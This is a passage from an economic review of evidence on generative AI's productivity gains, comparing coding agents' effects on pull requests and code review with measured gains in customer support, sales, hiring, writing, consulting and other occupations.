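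The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target for them. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, while the number for routine maintenance only kept pace with it. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

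The cost was modest compared with programmers' pay. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer, up from $42 the previous July, or about $19 per pull request. If AI caused only the 46% gain, each extra pull request cost about $61, less than an hour of a programmer's time in the hypothetical firm described earlier. These figures leave out the time colleagues spent on reviews.

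The company is close to a best case for AI coding tools, because it put no limit on spending on them and had hundreds of new code repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44%. In older ones the gain was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits METR's early finding that AI slowed down experts working on mature projects. He and colleagues also did not measure whether customers got more out of the product.

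### Who reads the code

In Chen and Stratton's data, agents slowed down code review. Reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by having AI tools review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%. People also reviewed less closely. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

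This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But engineers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault, and code that is hard to maintain causes trouble much later. The steep rise in incidents in the Faros AI data suggests that other companies have been less lucky or less careful.

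Other evidence suggests that reviewers are under pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% said their projects had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. Across 28 million test runs, activity was high on the side branches where developers try out changes, but flat or falling on the main version of the program.

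Public code from AI developers gives a less alarming picture. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% before agents existed, and it later fell below 30%.

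### How the three studies fit together

Pull requests rose about 150% on GitHub, 109% at the single company and 23% across the 718 firms. Differences between the groups explain the wide range. The GitHub developers chose to adopt the tools, and many of them had produced little before. The single company gave its engineers unlimited AI and a public target. The 718 firms include many engineers who used AI lightly or not at all.

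The studies may differ less on what happens after a pull request. Demirer and colleagues' model has two stages between pull requests and releases. The table shows the results of applying the model's formula to each study's rise in pull requests, using the weights fitted to autocomplete.

| Study | Rise in pull requests | Predicted rise in finished software | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | 150% | 28% | 30% (releases) |
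| Chen and Stratton | 23% | 11% | not significant, at most 12% (Jira) |
| He and colleagues, AI's estimated part | 46% | 17% | not measured |
| He and colleagues, whole rise | 109% | 26% | not measured |

The predictions fit both studies that measured finished work, but this is only weak support for the model, because a completed Jira task is not the same as a release and Chen and Stratton's result is also compatible with no rise at all. The fit means that a company can double its pull requests without contradicting the finding that firms' completed work rose by less than 12%. Customers of the single company may have seen only about a quarter more finished software.

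The calculation also suggests that the larger the rise in pull requests, the smaller the share of it that becomes finished software. That share is about half for a 23% rise but only about a fifth for a 150% rise, because reviewers have some spare capacity to handle small increases. If agents let experienced engineers complete 20% to 25% more pull requests, as the trials and workplace studies of individual programmers suggest, finished software would rise by roughly 10%.

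### Whether the limit is temporary

In the same model, the limit could ease quickly. With a single stage and equal weights, tripling the code raised output by 24%. If AI also helped people review and assemble code 50% faster, output would rise by 82% in total. Faster review without the extra code would add only 16%. A modest improvement in review therefore raises output far more once code is plentiful, which gives companies a strong reason to work on it.

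There are signs that the bottlenecks between writing code and releasing software are easing. Interactive agents already raise releases by twice as much as autocomplete did, and one company moved most of its code review to AI within months. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. The models have also improved a good deal since these studies collected most of their data.

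The studies disagree about whether the gains will arrive without much effort from firms. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing effect of Claude Code mainly to better models, because it rose when Opus 4.5 came out. A study by He and colleagues finds that gains grew as each developer used AI more, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. But the comparison with non-users is imprecise, because few of the company's developers still worked without AI by then. If practice matters most, firms that adopted agents in 2026 may see most of the benefit later. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised work around them.

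Automatic review will relieve the bottleneck only if it catches the faults that people would have caught. When AI both writes and approves a change, it may miss the same faults both times, and nobody has yet measured how well such code holds up over several years. People also still have to decide what to build, and O'Reilly lists design reviews, compliance and release procedures among the things that delayed software long before AI.

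Consumer apps face a further limit, because people have only so much time to find and use them, however well AI writes the code. Business software may depend less on finding an audience. A logistics company that builds a better delivery-route planner already has drivers who will use it.

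## Measured gains in other kinds of work

Experiments outside software have found gains from generative AI ranging from none, on average, for small businesses that got AI advice to as much as 130% on legal exercises. The best-known study of customer support found a gain of about 15%. By comparison, coding agents seem to let experienced programmers complete 20% to 25% more pull requests, which probably increases the amount of finished software by roughly 10%.

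These percentages mean little without knowing how much more must happen before each outcome has value. A customer who has received a refund needs nothing more from the company, but a memo helps only if somebody reads it and makes a better decision, and a pull request helps only once colleagues have reviewed and released it.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

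In "Generative AI at Work", by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The 2023 draft put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

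A resolved problem is close to final output, so this 15% gain probably benefits the company more than a 15% rise in pull requests would. Fewer customers also asked to speak to a supervisor and fewer new workers quit, benefits that the measure leaves out.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, that found much smaller gains in speed. In early 2024, the company randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired support workers. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how likely customers were to come back with the same problem within three days.

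The assistant saved little time partly because workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and even those chats were only about 4% shorter. It mainly helped workers identify the problem and propose a solution. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, and workers sometimes had to wait for a seller to approve the solution, so, as with code, speeding up one step did little for the whole job. The best-rated fifth of workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts with the assistant.

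Alibaba later tested an AI agent that handled chats itself, in an August 2024 trial with 647 workers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). The agent took on standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats, while a worker supervised and stepped in when needed. Chats about standard problems became 17% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Workers with the agent got slightly higher ratings on the chats they handled themselves, probably because they had more attention to spare.

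The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, in 65% less time than people took on similar ones. Customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The agent looks like a clear success if the company counts only resolved problems, but much less so if it also cares whether customers enjoy dealing with it. The time figures could also understate the labour saving, because a worker can help other customers while the agent is typing.

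### Online sales

Sales are a more direct measure of economic value than resolved chats. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024, some involving tens of millions of users or products.

A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2% to 3%, and some uses in advertising had no detectable effect. The gains depended partly on what the AI replaced. Shoppers in the chatbot's comparison group had no live help before buying, whereas the platform's search engine already used machine learning.

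Together, the four uses that raised sales were worth about $5 a year per consumer. More people bought something, but they didn't spend more per purchase or return more goods. Some of the extra sales may have come from other shops, in which case the economy gained much less than the platform did. The researchers weren't fully independent, since one worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

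### Advice for small businesses

Imas's review of research up to March 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a five-month experiment by Otis and colleagues (2023) with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some got a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide.

On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8% to 10%. Perhaps the more successful owners were better at telling good advice from bad, or had more money to act on it. The profits of very small businesses vary a lot, so 640 owners may be too few to detect a modest average gain.

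The same caution applies to coding, because none of the coding studies described earlier measured profit. A programmer who builds the wrong product twice as fast may not make more money, much like a shopkeeper who follows bad advice more efficiently.

### Job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested an AI that interviewed job applicants by voice. A partner recruitment firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

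Of the applicants interviewed by humans, 8.70% got a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there a month later. This means the firm could hire the same number of people with about 15% fewer interviews.

Recruiters don't seem to have made more offers by lowering their standards. People who accepted an offer after an AI interview were slightly more likely to stay for a month than those who accepted after a human one, and Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version reports no drop in the productivity of the people hired. The interviews probably improved, since the AI covered more of the required topics on average.

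About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% ran into technical problems. Even so, 78% of those offered a choice picked the AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks the technology currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment firm.

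Whether a worker is still in the job after a month is close to a measure of what a recruitment firm sells. Other recruitment research measures earlier outcomes. *Better Together* (2025) tests AI interviews that check whether applicants have the technical skills on their CVs. In one experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI gave its lowest rating. The researchers tracked who passed later interviews and who reported a new job on LinkedIn within five months, but not how well anyone did the job.

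### Writing and office documents

The best-known writing experiment is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time, and independent evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Taking 40% less time means producing 67% more per hour, about half the gain in the early web server exercise with GitHub Copilot. A 2025 replication described in *Epitome* had very similar results.

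The value of the faster writing is harder to judge. Most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), so the experiment largely compared ChatGPT's writing with people's. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalyses one of the tasks, a company-wide email on a sensitive subject, and finds that ChatGPT had large effects on which words and phrases the emails included. Evaluators may have been rewarding polish. No employees received the emails, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have understood the ones written with ChatGPT better.

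Advertising is a better test because researchers can see whether people click. Imas describes an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025) in which 2,310 people made 11,138 advertisements, each working with either another person or an AI. Those working with AI were about 73% more productive per worker at writing the text, though pairs of people made better images. The researchers then ran the advertisements and measured clicks.

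Book publishing resembles the app stores. Imas, citing Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), reports that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and that their average quality fell. Unlike with apps, there are signs that readers benefited. The 1,000 best new books each month in a category were better than before, although the top 100 were not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise the value readers get from books by 25% to 50%, though that depends on readers finding the good ones.

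Studies of ordinary office work have mostly measured activity. In an experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, Microsoft gave a randomly chosen group access to its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant (*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, 2025). Those with access created modestly more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents more often. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at about as many others. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a six-month follow-up with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, also tracked time spent on emails and how long documents took to complete.

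An increase in Word documents is comparable to an increase in commits, but it is probably even weaker evidence of economic value. Committed code at least has to work when someone runs the program, while an unnecessary report can take up ten minutes of each recipient's time.

### Consulting, law and accounting

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business exercises and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks the model could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work rated 40% higher, according to Imas. On a task the model could not do well, they performed 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that looked convincing.

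Later experiments used similar exercises. Among 776 employees at Procter & Gamble, AI improved the new product ideas of both individuals and teams. In a 2026 experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, less educated people gained the most from AI on a business problem. AI narrowed the performance gap between them and more educated people by about three quarters, but most of the gap returned when they worked without AI.

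*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes a similar experiment in law, a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which students did complex legal assignments with AI. They worked 50% to 130% faster, which presumably refers to output per hour and would mean they took 33% to 57% less time. They also wrote better documents. An AI tool that looked up legal sources made fewer citation errors, while a general reasoning model helped more with the analysis.

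All these experiments rely on graders, and a high grade is weak evidence of the work's final value. A client pays for a strategy that raises profits or a contract that holds up in court, and it may take years to find out whether the work did either. Code is easier to check because a program that passes its tests is at least partly right, while there is no equivalent test for a recommendation to close a factory.

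A 2025 study by Choi and Xie, cited by Fruits and Stout, found that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. But the accountants chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have been more efficient.

### Learning with AI

Tutoring could become one of the most valuable uses of AI, because a good human tutor is expensive and most students don't have one. But studies have found different effects on how much people learn when they work with AI.

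In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, when software outages cut off the assistant's suggestions, workers were still more productive than before they had the tool. This was especially true of those who had used it for longer, so workers had probably learned from it.

A small experiment described by Imas points the other way. Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest, and didn't finish significantly faster.

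Neither group had a tutor designed for teaching, so these results are only a rough guide to what such a tutor could do. Test scores are also an indirect measure of economic value, since most of the economic benefit of education comes years later in people's work. On current evidence, tutoring could add a great deal to the non-coding total or nothing.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Most people use chatbots for things that workplace experiments don't measure, such as planning a holiday or understanding a letter from the hospital. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues covered these uses too in a survey that offered users money to give up AI for a month. They estimated AI's value to US users at $172 billion a year by March 2026.

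The average value is the area, up to $500, under a curve fitted to the survey answers. The curve shows the share of users who would refuse each amount to give up AI for a month. If four users needed at least $2, $8, $15 and $600, the average would be about $131 with values capped at $500, but the median would be only $11.50. The survey's actual average is $124.50, and its median is $11.48.

The total therefore depends heavily on the few people who value AI most. If every user valued it at the median, the total would be about $16 billion a year. If the 12% of respondents who refused $500 would have needed $1,000 on average, it would be about $255 billion.

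Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to go without AI. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would pay would probably have given a lower total. The total could also be too low, because losing AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month, and respondents may have overlooked the AI built into search engines and other products.

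The estimate is still growing, but more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' online update gives $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Since March, the number of users has risen while the average value per user has fallen slightly.

Little of this value is likely to come from coding. In the survey, 83% of users looked up information with AI, 55% got practical guidance and 54% used it for writing. The 40% who got technical help include people who wanted help with maths or data. Users who got technical help valued AI more highly than others did, which gives coding more weight than its share of messages suggests. If they valued it twice as much as everyone else, and a quarter of that value came from code, code would account for 14% of the total, or about $25 billion. Code would have to provide nearly nine tenths of the value these users get from AI to reach half the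 total.

Most of this value doesn't show up in revenue because three quarters of the users surveyed had no paid subscription. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. Collis, a co-author, estimated that in 2024 American users got $97 billion of value from tools that earned about $7 billion in the US. Heavy users of coding agents, by contrast, usually pay by the token, so their spending rises with use. Coding therefore makes up a larger share of AI revenue than it would if chatbot users also paid for each answer.

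Comparing what chatbot users gain with what programmers' employers pay for coding agents would be unfair, though, because employers also get more from the agents than they pay for them, and a survey of individuals largely misses that benefit. Some developers turned down paid work in METR's second trial because they would have had to do half of it without AI, so programmers themselves may value the tools very highly.

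### Is the evidence outside coding weaker?

Average productivity gains are not obviously smaller outside software. Coupé and Wu (2025) combined results from many kinds of work in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and estimated an average gain of 17%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives gains of 14% to 15% in customer support, 26% in software and 50% in marketing output, with smaller gains in tasks that need deeper reasoning. These figures cover very different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the fields.

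The best studies of other kinds of work are no weaker in design than the best studies of coding. Alibaba and the shopping platform randomly assigned thousands of workers or millions of shoppers and measured customers' behaviour. METR's first trial randomised real coding tasks but had only 16 developers, and the GitHub and Microsoft studies of coding agents relied on people who chose to use them. Evidence on consulting, law and general writing is weaker than the evidence on coding because it comes mostly from exercises that graders scored.

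The larger problem is that most of the trials outside software tested models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the coding studies now include agents from 2026. The same developers went from being slower with AI to being faster in less than a year as coding tools improved. Other workers may have seen similar improvements that nobody has measured. In a 2024 trial with 300 professional translators, described by Fruits and Stout, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised the translators' earnings per minute by 16.1%. If that pattern has continued, the early trials understate what current models can do for translators, and perhaps for other office workers.

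The evidence is also thin, and often comes from only one or two employers in an occupation. In customer support, AI helped workers at one company resolve 15% more problems an hour, while it shortened chats at Alibaba by 1.1%. These two results give very different impressions of what AI does for support workers.

Researchers and AI companies also pay far more attention to programming than to other work. A 2025 review of 43 tests of AI agents, cited by Imas, found that computing occupations dominate the tests although they make up 7.6% of American jobs. Management tasks made up 1.4% of the tests' coverage, and legal tasks 0.3%. Companies tend to improve what they can test, so coding's lead may partly reflect where they have looked for gains.

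## Comparing occupations and firms on one scale

American workers in computing jobs report that generative AI saves them 4.8% of their working hours, a little over twice the average for all workers. But executives mostly name uses other than software when asked what their firms do with AI. In tests of AI on paid work, software development ranks first on one measure and fourth on another. Each of these surveys and tests uses the same questions or scoring for many kinds of work, so it can compare them, which separate trials of coding and customer support can't do.

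### Hours saved in American jobs

Bick, Blandin and Deming publish quarterly estimates in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, using an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the past week estimate how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. Workers who didn't use it are counted as saving no time.

| Occupation group | Hours saved, last quarter of 2024 | Hours saved, second quarter of 2026 |
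|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Management | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Business and finance | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Office support | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| All workers | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The latest figures come to nearly two hours of a 40-hour week for computing workers and about 50 minutes for the average worker. Computing was barely ahead of management in late 2024, but the gap has since widened. Office support started very low and has almost tripled.

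The quarterly figures are noisy because each round has about 3,500 employed respondents, and a group with 4% of the workforce supplies only about 140 of them. According to Bick and colleagues, the engineering figure fell from 3.2% to 1.4% in one quarter of 2025 and reached 3.9% in early 2026. Over the latest three quarters, computing workers saved roughly twice as much on average as all workers (4.3% versus 2.1%).

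That lead seems to come mainly from how many computing workers use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared individual occupations using four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. About 79% of software developers used generative AI at work, but so did about 80% of public relations specialists, chief executives and personal financial advisers. Only 8% of receptionists did.

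Across all jobs, 45% of workers used AI in May 2026. Dividing the average saving of 2.2% by that share gives about 4.8% per user. If 80% of computing workers use AI, the same calculation gives 6% per computing user, only a quarter more.

The survey may understate the largest gains because its top answer is "more than four hours", so a programmer who saves 20 hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves five. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). They found that 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% save between one and eight hours. If everyone in both groups saved only the minimum, the average would be almost an hour per worker, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week, which is already above Bick and colleagues' estimate. Many of the heaviest savers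 are probably programmers with coding agents, and if so, computing's true lead is more than twofold.

The 4.8% figure is much smaller than the 20% to 25% increase in pull requests that experienced engineers seem to get from agents, partly because computing jobs include network administrators as well as programmers, and the average includes people who don't use AI. Programmers also do a lot besides programming. Studies cited in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) put coding at between 9% and 61% of developers' time. If AI cuts the time a developer needs for a week's coding from 16 hours to 13, it saves 7.5% of a 40-hour week.

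Workers also estimate from memory, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If programmers overrate AI more than accountants do, the survey exaggerates programmers' lead.

Surveys have an advantage over chat records because they can ask for the user's occupation. Researchers who classify chats usually can't see it, so they tend to sort chats into generic tasks. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, a task that O*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Designing computer systems is a similarly broad category, so occupation shares estimated from chats probably overstate computing's share.

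Results also depend on which chats are studied. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, classified 790,000 work-related conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT use. The arts ranked first in that collection, while computing ranks first in Anthropic's data on Claude.

### Pay and output in Denmark and South Korea

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey to Danish payroll records, which let them check whether saved time affects pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. They compared how earnings and hours changed after the launch of ChatGPT for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't.

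Users reported saving about 2.8% of their hours, according to Tech.co's *Study*. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including software development, or among people who used chatbots every day.

The savings may still be real. A worker who gets 2.8% more done might earn 2.8% more if the employer passed on the whole gain, but if the employer passed on half, the rise would be too small for the study to rule out. The payroll records also end in December 2024, before coding agents spread, so they can't show how agents have affected developers since.

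AI created new work that took up some of the time it saved. Checking the quality of AI output and handling ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, and this share was highest among IT support staff and software developers. Many teachers now had to detect homework written by chatbots, even if they didn't use chatbots themselves.

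About 85% of the Danish users put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. By contrast, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found in a representative survey of South Korean workers that AI cut working time by 3.8%, but workers who saved more time hardly produced more because they mostly spent it on leisure during the working day. That leisure has value to the workers but doesn't give their employers more to sell.

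The disagreement affects estimates of coding's share of AI's economic value. Suppose programmers save twice as many hours as clerks but use only half of the saved time for work, while clerks use all of theirs for new tasks. The two groups then add the same amount of output per worker, although programmers are well ahead in the survey of hours saved.

### What firms report

A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Baily and colleagues report that 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors.

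Adoption figures count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm where agents write most of the code. Effects on profit are a closer measure of economic value, and they are much less common than adoption. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. The question covers all of a company's uses of AI together, so a software team could benefit greatly from AI even if the effect on the whole company is too small to notice.

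Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025. The changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI imply that it raised productivity by about 0.6% that year. Their direct estimates of the gain in output per worker were higher, at 1.7% for small firms and 2.1% for large ones. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue may lag behind real improvements, or that sales figures miss gains in quality. The executives may also have been too optimistic.

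The most common uses were marketing, product development, planning, forecasting and reporting. Productivity gains were mostly associated with new or better products and with reaching more customers, and hardly at all with cutting labour costs. These answers likely include some of the value of code, since a bank that uses coding agents to build a better mobile app would probably call that product development.

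The typical firm also spends very little on AI. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee in 2026, and the median small firm $357. By April 2026, the software company that doubled its pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. Over a year, that rate comes to about 40 times what the median large firm planned to spend per employee. A survey that gives every firm equal weight therefore mostly describes companies with chatbot subscriptions and few programmers.

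### Testing AI on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The researchers picked occupations with high total pay in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better on 47.6% of the tasks in a public subset of 220, and models have improved greatly since.

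Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used those 220 tasks to estimate what AI's work is worth in each occupation. They ran GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, and used another model to judge its results. If the AI's result was at least as good as the expert's, they credited it with the expert's hours multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, and otherwise with nothing. They then subtracted the cost of running the AI and divided the remainder by that cost.

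The average credit for computing was $188 a task, and the running cost was $1.56. Subtracting the cost leaves about $186, or $119 for every dollar spent on AI. That was the highest among the 13 occupation groups.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a cost, because the running costs are so small. Zeinali and colleagues leave out the time people spend reviewing the results. As an illustration, the last column of the table adds half an hour of checking per task, at the hourly wage implied by the study's figures.

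| Occupation group | AI matched or beat the expert | Credit per task | Running cost per task | Net value per dollar of AI | Net value per dollar with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | $188 | $1.56 | $119 | $4.60 |
| Engineering | 69% | $207 | $2.10 | $97 | $6.80 |
| Management | 79% | $137 | $1.58 | $86 | $4.00 |
| Office support | 38% | $27 | $2.73 | $9 | $1.00 |

Engineering overtakes computing once checking is included. Half an hour of a developer's time costs about $32, roughly 20 times as much as running the model.

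Computing's first place is also fragile because the group contains a single occupation, software developers, with five tasks, and the AI succeeded on four of them. If it had failed on one more task of average value, computing would have fallen to about $89 per dollar, behind engineering. When Zeinali and colleagues rank individual occupations by net value per unit of energy, software developers come fourth, after general managers, mechanical engineers and nurse practitioners.

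Zeinali and colleagues also compared the AI with experts who used AI. Averaged over all occupations, the net value per unit of energy fell by 70%, because those experts worked faster and their results were harder to match. This comparison is more realistic for software, where most developers already use AI.

The Remote Labor Index, a harder test made by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Somerstep and colleagues contrast this with GDPval, where AI beat experts more than half the time in some occupations, and attribute part of the difference to each test using its own custom tasks.

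Scores on the index have risen fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores pool projects of every kind, so they are evidence that AI is getting better at paid work in general, but they don't show whether it does better on software projects than on others.

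### What a test of capability omits

Patwardhan and colleagues list several kinds of work that GDPval leaves out, including physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's private software or conversations between people. Each GDPval task also comes with a complete brief, while employees often have to work out what the client wants. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

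These gaps affect some occupations more than others. A test can cover much of an editor's job by providing a manuscript to edit, but it covers less of a social worker's job, most of which involves talking to families. Software development is somewhere in between. Building a new web page from a clear description makes a fair test, but it shows little about how well AI can repair a system that a company has patched for ten years. In METR's first trial, AI slowed experts down on large, old projects when it was already doing well on tests.

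Scoring a failure as zero is also too generous where mistakes are expensive. If nine of the ten contracts a model drafts are as good as a lawyer's and the tenth contains a clause that costs the client $50,000, the model scores 90%, but the client would have been better off paying the lawyer. A programmer's mistakes can be just as costly, but automatic tests catch many of them before customers see them.

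Finally, an AI that does a task well in a test produces no value until somebody gives it that task in real work and uses the result. Somerstep and colleagues ran an agent on nearly 5,000 simulated workplace requests across nine occupations and found that the agent could do more of the work than people were asking AI to do.

### Why coding is ahead

An AI agent can test code by running it, reading the error message and trying again without supervision, and AI companies can use the same tests to train better models. Marketing plans have no comparable test. Easy testing probably explains why AI became so good at writing code, but it explains less about the value of that code, because people still have to review it, and reviewing seems to offset much of the gain.

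Coding is also entirely digital, which clearly matters when comparing programmers with janitors or nurses. But this doesn't fully explain the time programmers save, since office clerks also work on computers all day and save less than half as much time as computing workers. AI may be able to reach programmers' work more easily. A programmer's files are plain text that an agent can open and edit, while a clerk may work in a booking system that no outside tool can read. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan and Hatgis-Kessell, 2026) identifies privacy and proprietary systems as the main limits on further time savings, apart from the limits of chatbots themselves.

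Narayanan and Kapoor consider software development a sector with very few regulatory barriers and expect most other professions to change more slowly. In Denmark, some employers still ban chatbots for financial advisers, who handle sensitive data, and for legal professionals, who need to get their facts right. But in the United States, personal financial advisers use AI about as much as software developers do. Regulation may limit which tasks advisers give AI more than whether they use it.

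Some of programmers' lead may also come from having started early. Bick and colleagues find that people who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, and that experienced users apply it to more of their work. They suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tools on a task with obvious benefits, and can then use them elsewhere with little extra effort. Programmers had such a task as soon as autocomplete arrived. They also tend to choose their own tools, and Bick and colleagues find that people with a lot of autonomy adopt AI more than predictions of its usefulness would suggest.

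### Will other work catch up?

If coding leads mostly because it had a head start, other work should catch up. Wan and Hatgis-Kessell estimate that in 47% of occupations, today's models could greatly speed up at least half of the tasks. People rarely use Claude for 79% of the tasks where they expect substantial time savings. The unused potential seems large, and tools for office work are improving quickly.

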